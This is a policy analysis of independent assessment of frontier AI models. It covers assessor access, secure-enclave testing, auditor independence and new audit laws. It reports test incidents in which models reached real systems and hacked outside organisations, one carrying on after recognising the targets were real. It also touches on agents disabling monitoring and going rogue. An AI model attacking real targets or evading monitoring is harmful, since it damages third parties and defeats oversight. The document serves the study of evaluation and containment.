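| Written reasoning | 1 | No |
| Token probabilities and fine-tuning | 2 | No, but possible with the weights |
| Activations and gradients | 3 | No, but possible with the weights |
| Copy of the weights | Not included | Yes |
| Training data | Topics at 1, detailed breakdown at 3 | Yes |
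| Records of internal use | Not included | No |
| Time | At least 20 working days at 1 and 2, longer at 3 | No minimum |

Charnock and colleagues describe level 1 access as giving assessors minimal time, although it includes at least 20 working days, more than many assessors have had. They think developers can clearly provide level 2 access today.

S. 2938 goes further than level 3 by letting the Secretary of Energy ask for the weights. With the weights, the code and enough computers, the department could fine-tune the model and read its activations without the developer watching. But the bill does not list records of internal use, which would be among the best evidence of how often incidents happen. If the Secretary asked for those records, a developer could object that they are not "necessary to carry out the program". Listing them in the bill would prevent that dispute.

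### What assessors have had

Outside assessors have often had only days to test a model. Charnock and colleagues report that those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less before release. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra. Under the EU's code, 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, and in January 2026 no leading developer seemed to have allowed more than that.

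AISI's plans from 2024 give an idea of what testers can do in a week. It sorted its tests into three tiers:

1. Automated tests take a few days to run, and one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
2. Tests with manual work on prompts and new attacks take one to two weeks.
3. Full expert red-teaming and studies with human participants can take several weeks.

An assessor with one week can run automated tests but has little time to investigate a surprising result. AISI considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar model, though it had no settled definition of "similar". If the assessor has four weeks instead, the developer may change the model considerably in that time and release something different from what the assessor tested.

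Government institutes have had some of the deepest access to safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have let UK AISI and its American counterpart test several versions of their filters, and have given them details of the filters' design and known weaknesses. Other assessors have had to rely more on developers' word. METR was assured by OpenAI that its findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, but an assessor can't check such an assurance without seeing those results.

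Assessors may also see much more than they can publish. After Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described plans to give METR all the transcripts and let it query the models. The public would at first get one lightly redacted transcript, because Anthropic wanted to protect the victims. Protecting victims is a good reason to withhold names, but readers must then rely heavily on METR to tell them if Anthropic's account is wrong.

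### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving assessors access. Each extra copy of the weights increases the risk of theft, and a thief could remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. Even partial access can reveal trade secrets. Token probabilities can expose details of a model's size and design, and researchers have shown that gradients and activations may make it possible to reconstruct parts of a model. An assessor who works for several companies may also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) has produced an Access–Risk Matrix to help evaluators and developers weigh such risks.

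Casper and colleagues reply that a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on such knowledge, because AI companies regularly hire from one another. This seems right for know-how, but stolen weights would do more damage than a departing employee's memory of how the model was trained.

Some material is also hard to share lawfully. Training sets and usage logs contain personal data, and EU data-protection law requires a legal basis for passing it on and restricts sending it abroad. Developers may have promised customers by contract that outsiders will not read their conversations. Training sets may include copyrighted books, and audits of public datasets have found child sexual abuse material, which is a crime to possess in many countries. S. 2938 would require developers to hand over training data on request but does not mention privacy, copyright or trade secrets,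 so courts might have to decide which law prevails.

A developer can often answer an assessor's question without handing over the data. For example, if the assessor wants to know how often agents tried to disable monitoring in 40 million internal sessions, the developer could run an agreed search on its own computers and report the count. Reading 1,000 random sessions would be a weak check on the search. Even if all 1,000 were clean, the true rate could be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, or 120,000 sessions with an incident. It would be better to plant known incidents in the logs and see whether the search finds them.

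### Testing without exchanging secrets

The simplest way to protect a model is to have assessors work at the developer's offices. The developer can give them temporary accounts, record which files they open and keep outside devices away from the model. Outside inspectors work on site in other industries too. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, has more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, who visit nuclear sites.

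Assessors can also work remotely through a research interface. They send an instruction, such as "fine-tune the model on these examples", and the developer's computers carry it out and return the result, so the weights stay on the developer's computers. Assessors can practise on a mock model first. The developer still has to watch for combinations of results that would reveal the weights, and somebody has to settle disputes over which requests are too risky.

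Both arrangements protect the model better than the test, because the developer controls the computers. Apollo Research told NIST that red-teaming is effective only if developers don't know the red team's methods. Leaks seem common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models.

Trask and colleagues propose running the test in a secure enclave, a protected environment on a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. It works like this:

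1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to sign messages that nobody else can forge.
2. The developer or the assessor rents a computer with such a chip and starts the software that both have agreed on. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key.
3. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters the software. Each side checks that the hash matches what it agreed to.
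4. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the code that runs the model. The assessor sends in the encrypted questions and the scoring code.
5. Each side inspects the other's code. Either may hide parts of its code, but the hidden parts can use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
6. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever is meant to have them, and shuts down.

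Each side can keep its secrets from the other, but both have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company not to collude against them.

A small trial in 2024 showed that the basic arrangement works. Anthropic supplied the model, UK AISI supplied the questions, and OpenMined, which makes privacy software, provided the system. The test took less than two hours once everything was in place, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). But neither Anthropic nor UK AISI had real secrets to protect, because the model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the questions were five items from a public biology dataset.

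In the 2026 pilot, which used real confidential material, Trask and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from AILuminate, a safety test that covers weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards. They chose only prompts that no model had ever processed. Staff at AVERI, a non-profit that studies AI auditing, decrypted the answers and judged them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test on the same model with its own private prompts.

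The pilot still required a lot of trust in Google. The assessors could not inspect everything that ran, because removing all of Google's private code would have taken too much engineering, and AVERI accepted this limit. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its hash. Google also provided the cloud computer and the service that signed and verified the report on the software. Assessors therefore had to rely on Google for part of the proof that Google had not seen their prompts. Many of the paper's authors work for Google, though the paper does report these weaknesses.

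The pilot also ran only a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on a single chip, while the largest models would need many connected enclaves. It tested answers to prompts, not agents that work for hours in a simulated network. Trask and colleagues estimate that the encryption adds less than 5% to the computing needed. The legal agreements and code review caused more delay.

One speculative proposal is that an enclave could also stop a model that tampers with its own test software, because the hash would no longer match. This seems doubtful as described, since the chip measures each layer of software as it loads, so a later change might go unnoticed unless the system kept measuring.

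Hashes could also show that the tested model is the released one. The enclave would record a hash of the weights during the test, and the assessor would publish it. After release, the developer's servers would produce a signed hash of the weights they were running, and anyone could compare the two. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could confirm which model a test ran on without revealing the model. A simpler form already exists in a Microsoft service, where a public policy lists the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

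A matching hash is strong evidence that the weights are identical, but a mismatch is hard to interpret, because changing a single number produces a different hash. A developer that updates its model weekly would fail the check every week, even if nothing important had changed. The comparison must also include filters and tools, since a developer could release the tested weights with weaker safeguards.

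### Keeping tests contained

Whoever runs a test has a duty to prevent it from affecting outsiders. Several testers failed to do so in 2026. Irregular, a company that runs simulated hacking challenges for AI developers, had some test computers that were connected to the internet by mistake, and models from four developers used the connection to break into real organisations' systems.

| Developer | Made public | Real targets |
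|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three organisations |
| OpenAI | 4 August | One website |
| Meta | 5 August | One online service |
| Google | 18 September | Three companies |

Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. When the models reached real systems, they mostly assumed these were part of the exercise. In the most serious case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. The two victims Anthropic had contacted by the time of its report had not noticed anything.

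The models reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. The oldest recognised that they were real and carried on, another considered the possibility but then reasoned that they were not, and the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Griffin and Metz, *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*). Anthropic instead described a misunderstanding with its partner, and said that either could have caught the mistake with better checks. Irregular replied that the Meta case involved no escape from the test environment and no sophisticated hacking (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*).

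Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, similarly argues that the cases show a problem in managing a supplier, because they came from one faulty test environment. If four developers had independently lost control of their models, the cases would have been evidence about what models can do. This is a good reason not to count them as four independent failures. But capability still matters, because a model that was bad at hacking would have done little harm with the same connection.

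Constantin also reports that Irregular told the developers in late July, seven weeks before Google confirmed its part. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular outlines its corrective measures and promises a white paper on secure testing. One critic told The Record that nothing in the company's post was "falsifiable by an outside reader" and that it had no dates, no named people in charge of the fixes and no criteria for checking them.

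A government programme could make the same mistakes. In July, UK AISI's agents attacked a real software project after the institute had deliberately given them internet access. Before a test, testers should run a harmless program on every test computer to try to reach the internet, and go ahead only if every attempt fails. During the test, somebody should monitor the network and be able to stop everything at once.

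Testers should also avoid instructions that become dangerous if the isolation fails, such as telling a model that everything it can reach is simulated. "Attack only these three addresses" is safer because it remains correct if the model turns out to have internet access. It also doesn't reveal whether the targets are real, so it can be used in a blind test.

Containment matters more as assessors get deeper access. The Claude models in these tests had no filters but still had their safety training, which a helpful-only version would lack. S. 2938 directs the Department of Energy to recommend containment protocols, but it sets no isolation rules for the department's own tests and does not specify who pays if a test causes damage.

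### The EU's powers

The European Union already has some of the powers that S. 2938 would create. They took effect on 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand the documents that providers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must give its legal reasons and set a deadline, and it can fine a provider for false or misleading answers.

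Article 92 empowers the AI Office to evaluate models and to access them through a programming interface or other technical means. The article mentions source code but not weights or usage logs, though "other technical means" may well cover them. The Commission can also talk to the provider informally before using either power.

Before August, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill for access to models. OpenAI offered it access to a new model while Anthropic was still under pressure to provide access to Mythos, according to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. A spokesman said that once the Commission's powers took effect, it would make sure to get access to Mythos if needed.

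In its first reported use of those powers, the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about safety, security and how they train their models (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The requests are a preliminary step that may lead to formal investigations (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

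The Commission did not name the recipients. *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Commission had not asked every provider because it had already been in close contact with some. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company that received no request had already answered the questions or had never been asked them.

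The AI Office may also be short of staff. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Even if all 38 worked on safety, it would have fewer than three people for each company that received a request. That may be enough to read the answers, but thorough testing of a single model can take a team several weeks. The Office will probably need outside experts for much of its testing, and they will have to be independent of the companies they examine.

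## What makes an assessor independent

S. 2938 calls for independent third-party assessments but does not explain what makes an assessor independent. A third-party assessor may still rely on the developer for money, access or future work. Judging its independence means asking:

- who chooses the assessor;
- who pays it;
- who decides what it examines;
- who can stop it from publishing;
- who checks its work;
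- what other business it has with the developer.

An assessor can be independent of a company in some ways but not others. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free tokens to run them, according to METR's *Featured Research*. A company that disliked METR's reports could stop providing both.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

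The best experimental evidence on what makes auditors honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised trial with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had needed a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the plant and the regulator. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking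 all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants. At about half of them, picked at random, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
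4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat readings earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated the readings at some of the plants that still chose and paid their own auditors. At those plants, auditors had reported 7% of readings for airborne particles as over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

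| Measure | Plants chose and paid auditors | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Particle readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that the colleges put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at plants under the reformed one. The improvement therefore came mainly from the incentives rather than from more honest firms joining the scheme.

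Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mostly for extreme violations, so the dirtiest plants risked the most from an honest report.

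The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could keep the higher fee and do no work if nobody repeated the measurements, and a reputation for leniency would still win customers if auditors were not assigned at random. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus helped, but this before-and-after comparison was not part of the randomised design. The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have begun colluding with the auditors.

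### Do the lessons carry over to AI?

AI companies choose their assessors, as Gujarat's factories did. Even non-profit assessors that refuse the companies' money need access, which can influence them in a similar way. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually frank about this influence. METR studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start running without their developers' knowledge. Because it needed good working relationships, METR let any company withdraw silently until that company had approved the use of its private information, and it rarely contested redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

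There is no sign that METR reported anything false, and its main conclusion was unflattering to the companies. It found that their agents could plausibly have started small rogue operations, though not very robust ones. A more likely problem is that bad results get left out. If five companies join a study and the one with the worst results leaves silently, readers see four reassuring cases and don't know there was a fifth. Paying METR from a common pool would not prevent this. A law that guaranteed access would help much more, because the assessor could then publish a harsh report without being shut out of the next assessment.

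Random assignment also works better with a larger pool of assessors than AI has. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms worked at the plants. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) listed six third-party evaluators of advanced AI and named a partner organisation for only two. The list was not exhaustive, and there are more evaluators now, but they are not interchangeable. A lottery might assign a biosecurity group to investigate whether a model deceives its operators. Officials could draw lots within each speciality, but some specialities may have only one qualified group.

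Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations, which might be an advantage of a small market. But they add that recent American history shows this incentive is not enough without oversight.

Repeat measurements are harder to adapt to AI testing. In Gujarat, two teams with the same equipment could test the same chimney within two weeks. AI assessors have no agreed instrument, and their results depend so much on the test harness and the instructions that two honest assessors may disagree.

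Rare incidents make the problem worse. Suppose an assessor reports incidents in 2 of 200 runs, or 1%, when the true rate is 5%. A 20% recheck, as in Gujarat, would repeat 40 runs. About 40% of the time, those runs would contain at most one incident, as they usually would if the true rate were 1%. Having another assessor score the original transcripts would be better, since both would judge the same events. This would catch an assessor who overlooked incidents, but not one who chose mild scenarios.

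Finally, plants in Gujarat were legally required to undergo an audit, and the regulator could close them. A developer in a voluntary scheme can refuse an assessor it dislikes. S. 2938 would remove that option, but a bad result under the bill would not stop a release, so honest reports might change developers' behaviour less than they changed the plants'. The trial is strong evidence that letting companies choose and pay their auditors can ruin an audit system, even one with strict rules on paper, but weaker evidence that the same four reforms would work as well for AI.

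### Ways to choose and pay assessors

| Design | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires an assessor | Developer | Developer | Assessors compete to please the developer |
| Donors fund an assessor | Developer, by granting access | Donors | Developer can withdraw access |
| Levy without assignment | Developer | All developers, through a common fund | Assessors still want the developer to choose them again |
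| Levy with assignment | Government or another outside body | All developers, through a common fund | Needs a law and enough assessors |
| Government tests the system itself | Government | Taxpayers | Political pressure and limited staff |

The developer-pays design is the easiest to start, and its funding grows with the industry, but it recreates the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Donations avoid that conflict. METR's money comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as UK AISI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is a large sum for a non-profit, but relying on donations for a permanent national programme would be risky, because donors can lose interest or prefer to fund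 work on some risks over others.

A compulsory levy would provide steadier funding. If assessments cost $60 million a year and six developers split the bill equally, each would pay $10 million, which might be too much for the smallest. If they instead paid in proportion to the computing they use for training, the largest might pay half the total. It would still have little power over assessors, because it could not legally withhold the money after a critical report.

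A levy alone does not stop assessors from competing to please developers, because a developer that chooses its own assessor can still choose a lenient one. An outside body therefore needs to assign the assessors. It should let a developer object to a particular assessor, but only for a good reason, such as a recent job at a rival. If there were four qualified assessors, a developer allowed three unexplained objections could pick its own by rejecting the rest. Drawing lots among the qualified assessors would stop officials from sending a friendly assessor to a favoured company and a hostile one to a company in dispute with the administration.

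Gruetzemacher and colleagues propose an international consortium to coordinate assessments. They argue that the existing system has too few evaluators and too little independence, uses effort poorly and creates perverse incentives. A consortium would also simplify coordination. If six developers, six evaluators and four regulators each deal directly with every member of the other two groups, there are 84 relationships to manage. If each deals only with the consortium, there are 16.

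A consortium could also widen the range of risks that assessors study. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that evaluators working with the leading developers seemed to focus only on extreme risks and neglect broader social ones. That neglect would matter for S. 2938, which counts damage to labour markets as an incident. Developers would also belong to the consortium, which is the main reason to doubt its independence. If they could vote on assignments or budgets, they would still be helping to choose their own assessors, though less directly. They could give technical advice without a vote on either.

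For a compulsory programme, the best of these designs seems to be a levy combined with assigning assessors by lot. An assessor would need a term of perhaps two years, because AI companies are complicated and take time to understand. Duflo and colleagues make a similar point about financial auditors, who may need more than a year with a client because they first have to learn its books.

### Embedded evaluators

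On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

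On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company hardware and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in enough detail to compare them with METR's at Anthropic.

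| Question | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each person |
| Who pays? | METR takes no money from AI companies | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| What can they see? | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
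| What can they publish? | Their findings, with redactions that they can publicly dispute | Findings on released models only, with redactions |

Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, and Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, so the public will not learn from this pilot whether OpenAI's most dangerous unreleased model behaves well. This is a serious limit, because one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model. But Transluce will give its unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the company's managers will see the findings. It will also report which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

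Apollo has longer, at four months, but OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for reasons that include security and intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if other employees approach Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule may well keep an employee with a serious complaint from speaking up.

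Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also says the programme supports its commitments under the White House's voluntary AI accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that claim plausible and welcomes the choice of assessors, but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. That conclusion seems fair based on the published terms.

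Goodfire will help debug OpenAI's models during training, and the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro. This may make the models safer, but a company that helps fix a model has a reason to think the fixes worked, so somebody else should assess the result.

### Closeness and capture

Working inside a company lets assessors find problems they could not see from outside. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Outsiders who saw only the finished products would probably have missed these weaknesses.

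Assessors risk capture, in which they come to share the outlook of the people they are meant to judge. They eat lunch with the developer's staff and may hope to work there one day. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator, so a bank cannot remove them, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

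Rotating staff reduces capture but loses knowledge of the company. If new assessors need two months to learn how a company works, they spend a third of a six-month posting learning, but only a twelfth of a two-year posting. One compromise is to replace part of the team every six months. A waiting period before an assessor may take a job with the developer would also help, and OpenAI's protocols include "cool off periods", according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

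METR keeps its embedded team's work at Anthropic separate from its other projects with the company. This protects Anthropic's secrets but prevents METR's other researchers from checking the team's conclusions against the evidence. An outside reviewer with the same access as the team could check them. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and publish assessments promptly, which would make it harder for a company to influence a report by controlling who speaks or by delaying it.

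Anthropic says its evaluators should own no stake in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Its partnership with the consulting firm Accenture will test that standard. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to evaluate Anthropic's models, and both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand this kind of work, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so a damning report on a popular model could hurt its sales. Accenture could reduce the conflict by publishing what it earns from installing each developer's models and keeping its evaluators' pay separate from those sales.

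Anthropic has so far given its other evaluators less freedom than it has given METR. It is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it needs time to build a working relationship with new evaluators. That may be reasonable for a trial, but an assessor that hopes to reach a higher tier has a reason to avoid displeasing Anthropic.

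### Too few assessors

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of METR's team, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and says Anthropic should add evaluators as its models become more capable. His point about numbers is convincing, but six people with a narrow question can still find important faults.

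The shortage affects how assessors work. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. They warned that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. If the agents run on a developer's models, the assessor also depends on the industry for its tools.

Some rules that protect independence or secrecy would make the shortage worse. The companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If the rule applied to whole organisations, four assessors could cover at most four developers at once. Applying it to individual employees would protect secrets almost as well and let a large assessor work with several companies. A levy could pay to train more evaluators, but people with the right skills can also work for developers, so assessors would probably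 have to offer competitive salaries.

Some critics conclude that governments should do the testing themselves because only they have the security clearances and resources. A law can give governments access even if the developer dislikes their reports, which is a great advantage. Governments can also protect secrets better than a small non-profit. METR, for example, disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

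The need for security clearances does not rule out private assessors, since a government can clear their staff or use the research centres that already work for it. Governments do not necessarily have more capacity, either. METR's $71 million in new commitments is about seven times CAISI's annual budget, although METR may spend it over several years. Governments also have conflicts of interest, because they buy AI systems, use them for spying and defence, and want their countries' companies to succeed. A government could use its legal powers to secure access, then assign all but the few secret tests to private assessors. Those assessors could also recheck a sample of the government's results, with cleared staff handling anything secret.

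## What audit laws and standards require

Suppose a developer's safety plan promises 1,000 test runs before every release. An outsider could examine that promise in three ways:

- In a compliance check, an auditor asks whether the developer did the 1,000 runs and acted on the results.
- In an adequacy review, an auditor asks whether 1,000 runs of that test would catch the dangers that matter.
- In a fresh test, an assessor runs the model again and counts the incidents.

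Only a fresh test produces an incident rate. A compliance check can confirm that a developer reported its own figure correctly, and an adequacy review can conclude that the figure comes from too few runs or the wrong tasks, but neither produces a new measurement. S. 2938 calls for data on the likelihood of adverse incidents, so it needs fresh tests. The audit laws that American states passed in 2026 mostly provide for compliance checks, while the EU's code of practice calls for fresh tests, with exceptions.

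### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which passed as SB 315, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. From 1 January 2028, these developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including the capabilities it treats as dangerous, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using models inside the company. Every year, the developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance.

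The auditor therefore compares what the developer did with what the developer promised. The Act sets no minimum for those promises. The developer chooses its own thresholds and tests, and an auditor who thinks they are too weak has no standard in the Act to judge them by. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) accurately describes the change as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes operate as intended, but the developer decides what is intended.

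The audit report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The assessment of controls comes closest to an adequacy review, because the auditor must examine whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real power. An auditor might report, for example, that nobody in the safety team could delay a release.

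A careful auditor can also check some of the developer's published numbers. The audited part of the Act requires developers to publish a summary of risk assessment results with each new model, and it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer announces no incidents in 1,000 runs and its logs show four, the auditor has good grounds to report the discrepancy. The duty to report critical safety incidents to the state is in a different part of the Act, so the yearly audit does not directly cover whether the developer reported every incident. It does cover the developer's own procedures for identifying and responding to incidents.

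Auditors can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require them to read these materials on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Those restrictions suit a review of policies but would make it very hard to count incidents again across thousands of transcripts.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. If officials ask for the report, the Act again entitles them to a redacted version. Another clause exempts unredacted reports the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to see some. But nothing in the Act clearly requires a developer to hand one over.

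Under the Illinois Act, a developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is trivial. S. 2938 would impose a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The Illinois penalties apply only to developers, so a careless auditor risks its reputation but not a fine under the Act.

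The developer chooses and pays the auditor, the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat. However, neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other, and the payment must not depend on the findings.

California's and New York's laws on advanced models do not require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) wrote in July that no other American AI law required a third-party audit. It added that Virginia has told state officials to study whether a system of independent verification organisations would work, and that a draft federal bill would license such organisations.

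### California and New York

California's governor signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither requires any developer to have an audit.

SB 813 creates a state scheme for approving assessors. The Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An applicant proposes its own benchmarks, measures and methods, and the agency considers its expertise, staff and conflicts of interest. The criteria include skill in assessing the risks of an AI system "in operation", so a designated organisation might well do fresh tests. But developers don't have to use the scheme, and the law does not specify who should receive the results if they do. Each designated organisation reports yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and funding, but it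 doesn't have to report its findings.

The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, calls the bill a voluntary and flexible framework. Under one clause, a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an AI system may treat an audit to a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A developer might therefore pay for an audit to improve its position in a future lawsuit.

An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a commission to write two sets of standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The minimum standards would have covered whether a system met legal requirements, and the advanced standards whether it went substantially beyond them. Auditors could have used the advanced standards in an adequacy review. The enacted law includes neither the commission nor the standards.

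AB 1405 regulates auditors more directly. From 2029, anyone must join a public registry before offering, selling or conducting a covered AI audit in California, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, is likely one such law. A group that only measures how often a model misbehaves probably would not have to register.

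The auditor gives its report to the company, which has no duty under AB 1405 to publish it. The report must cover the results, the basis for them, and whether the company followed its own safety protocols. It must also describe the audit's limitations, including any material gaps in evidence or access, such as the auditor having seen only short test runs.

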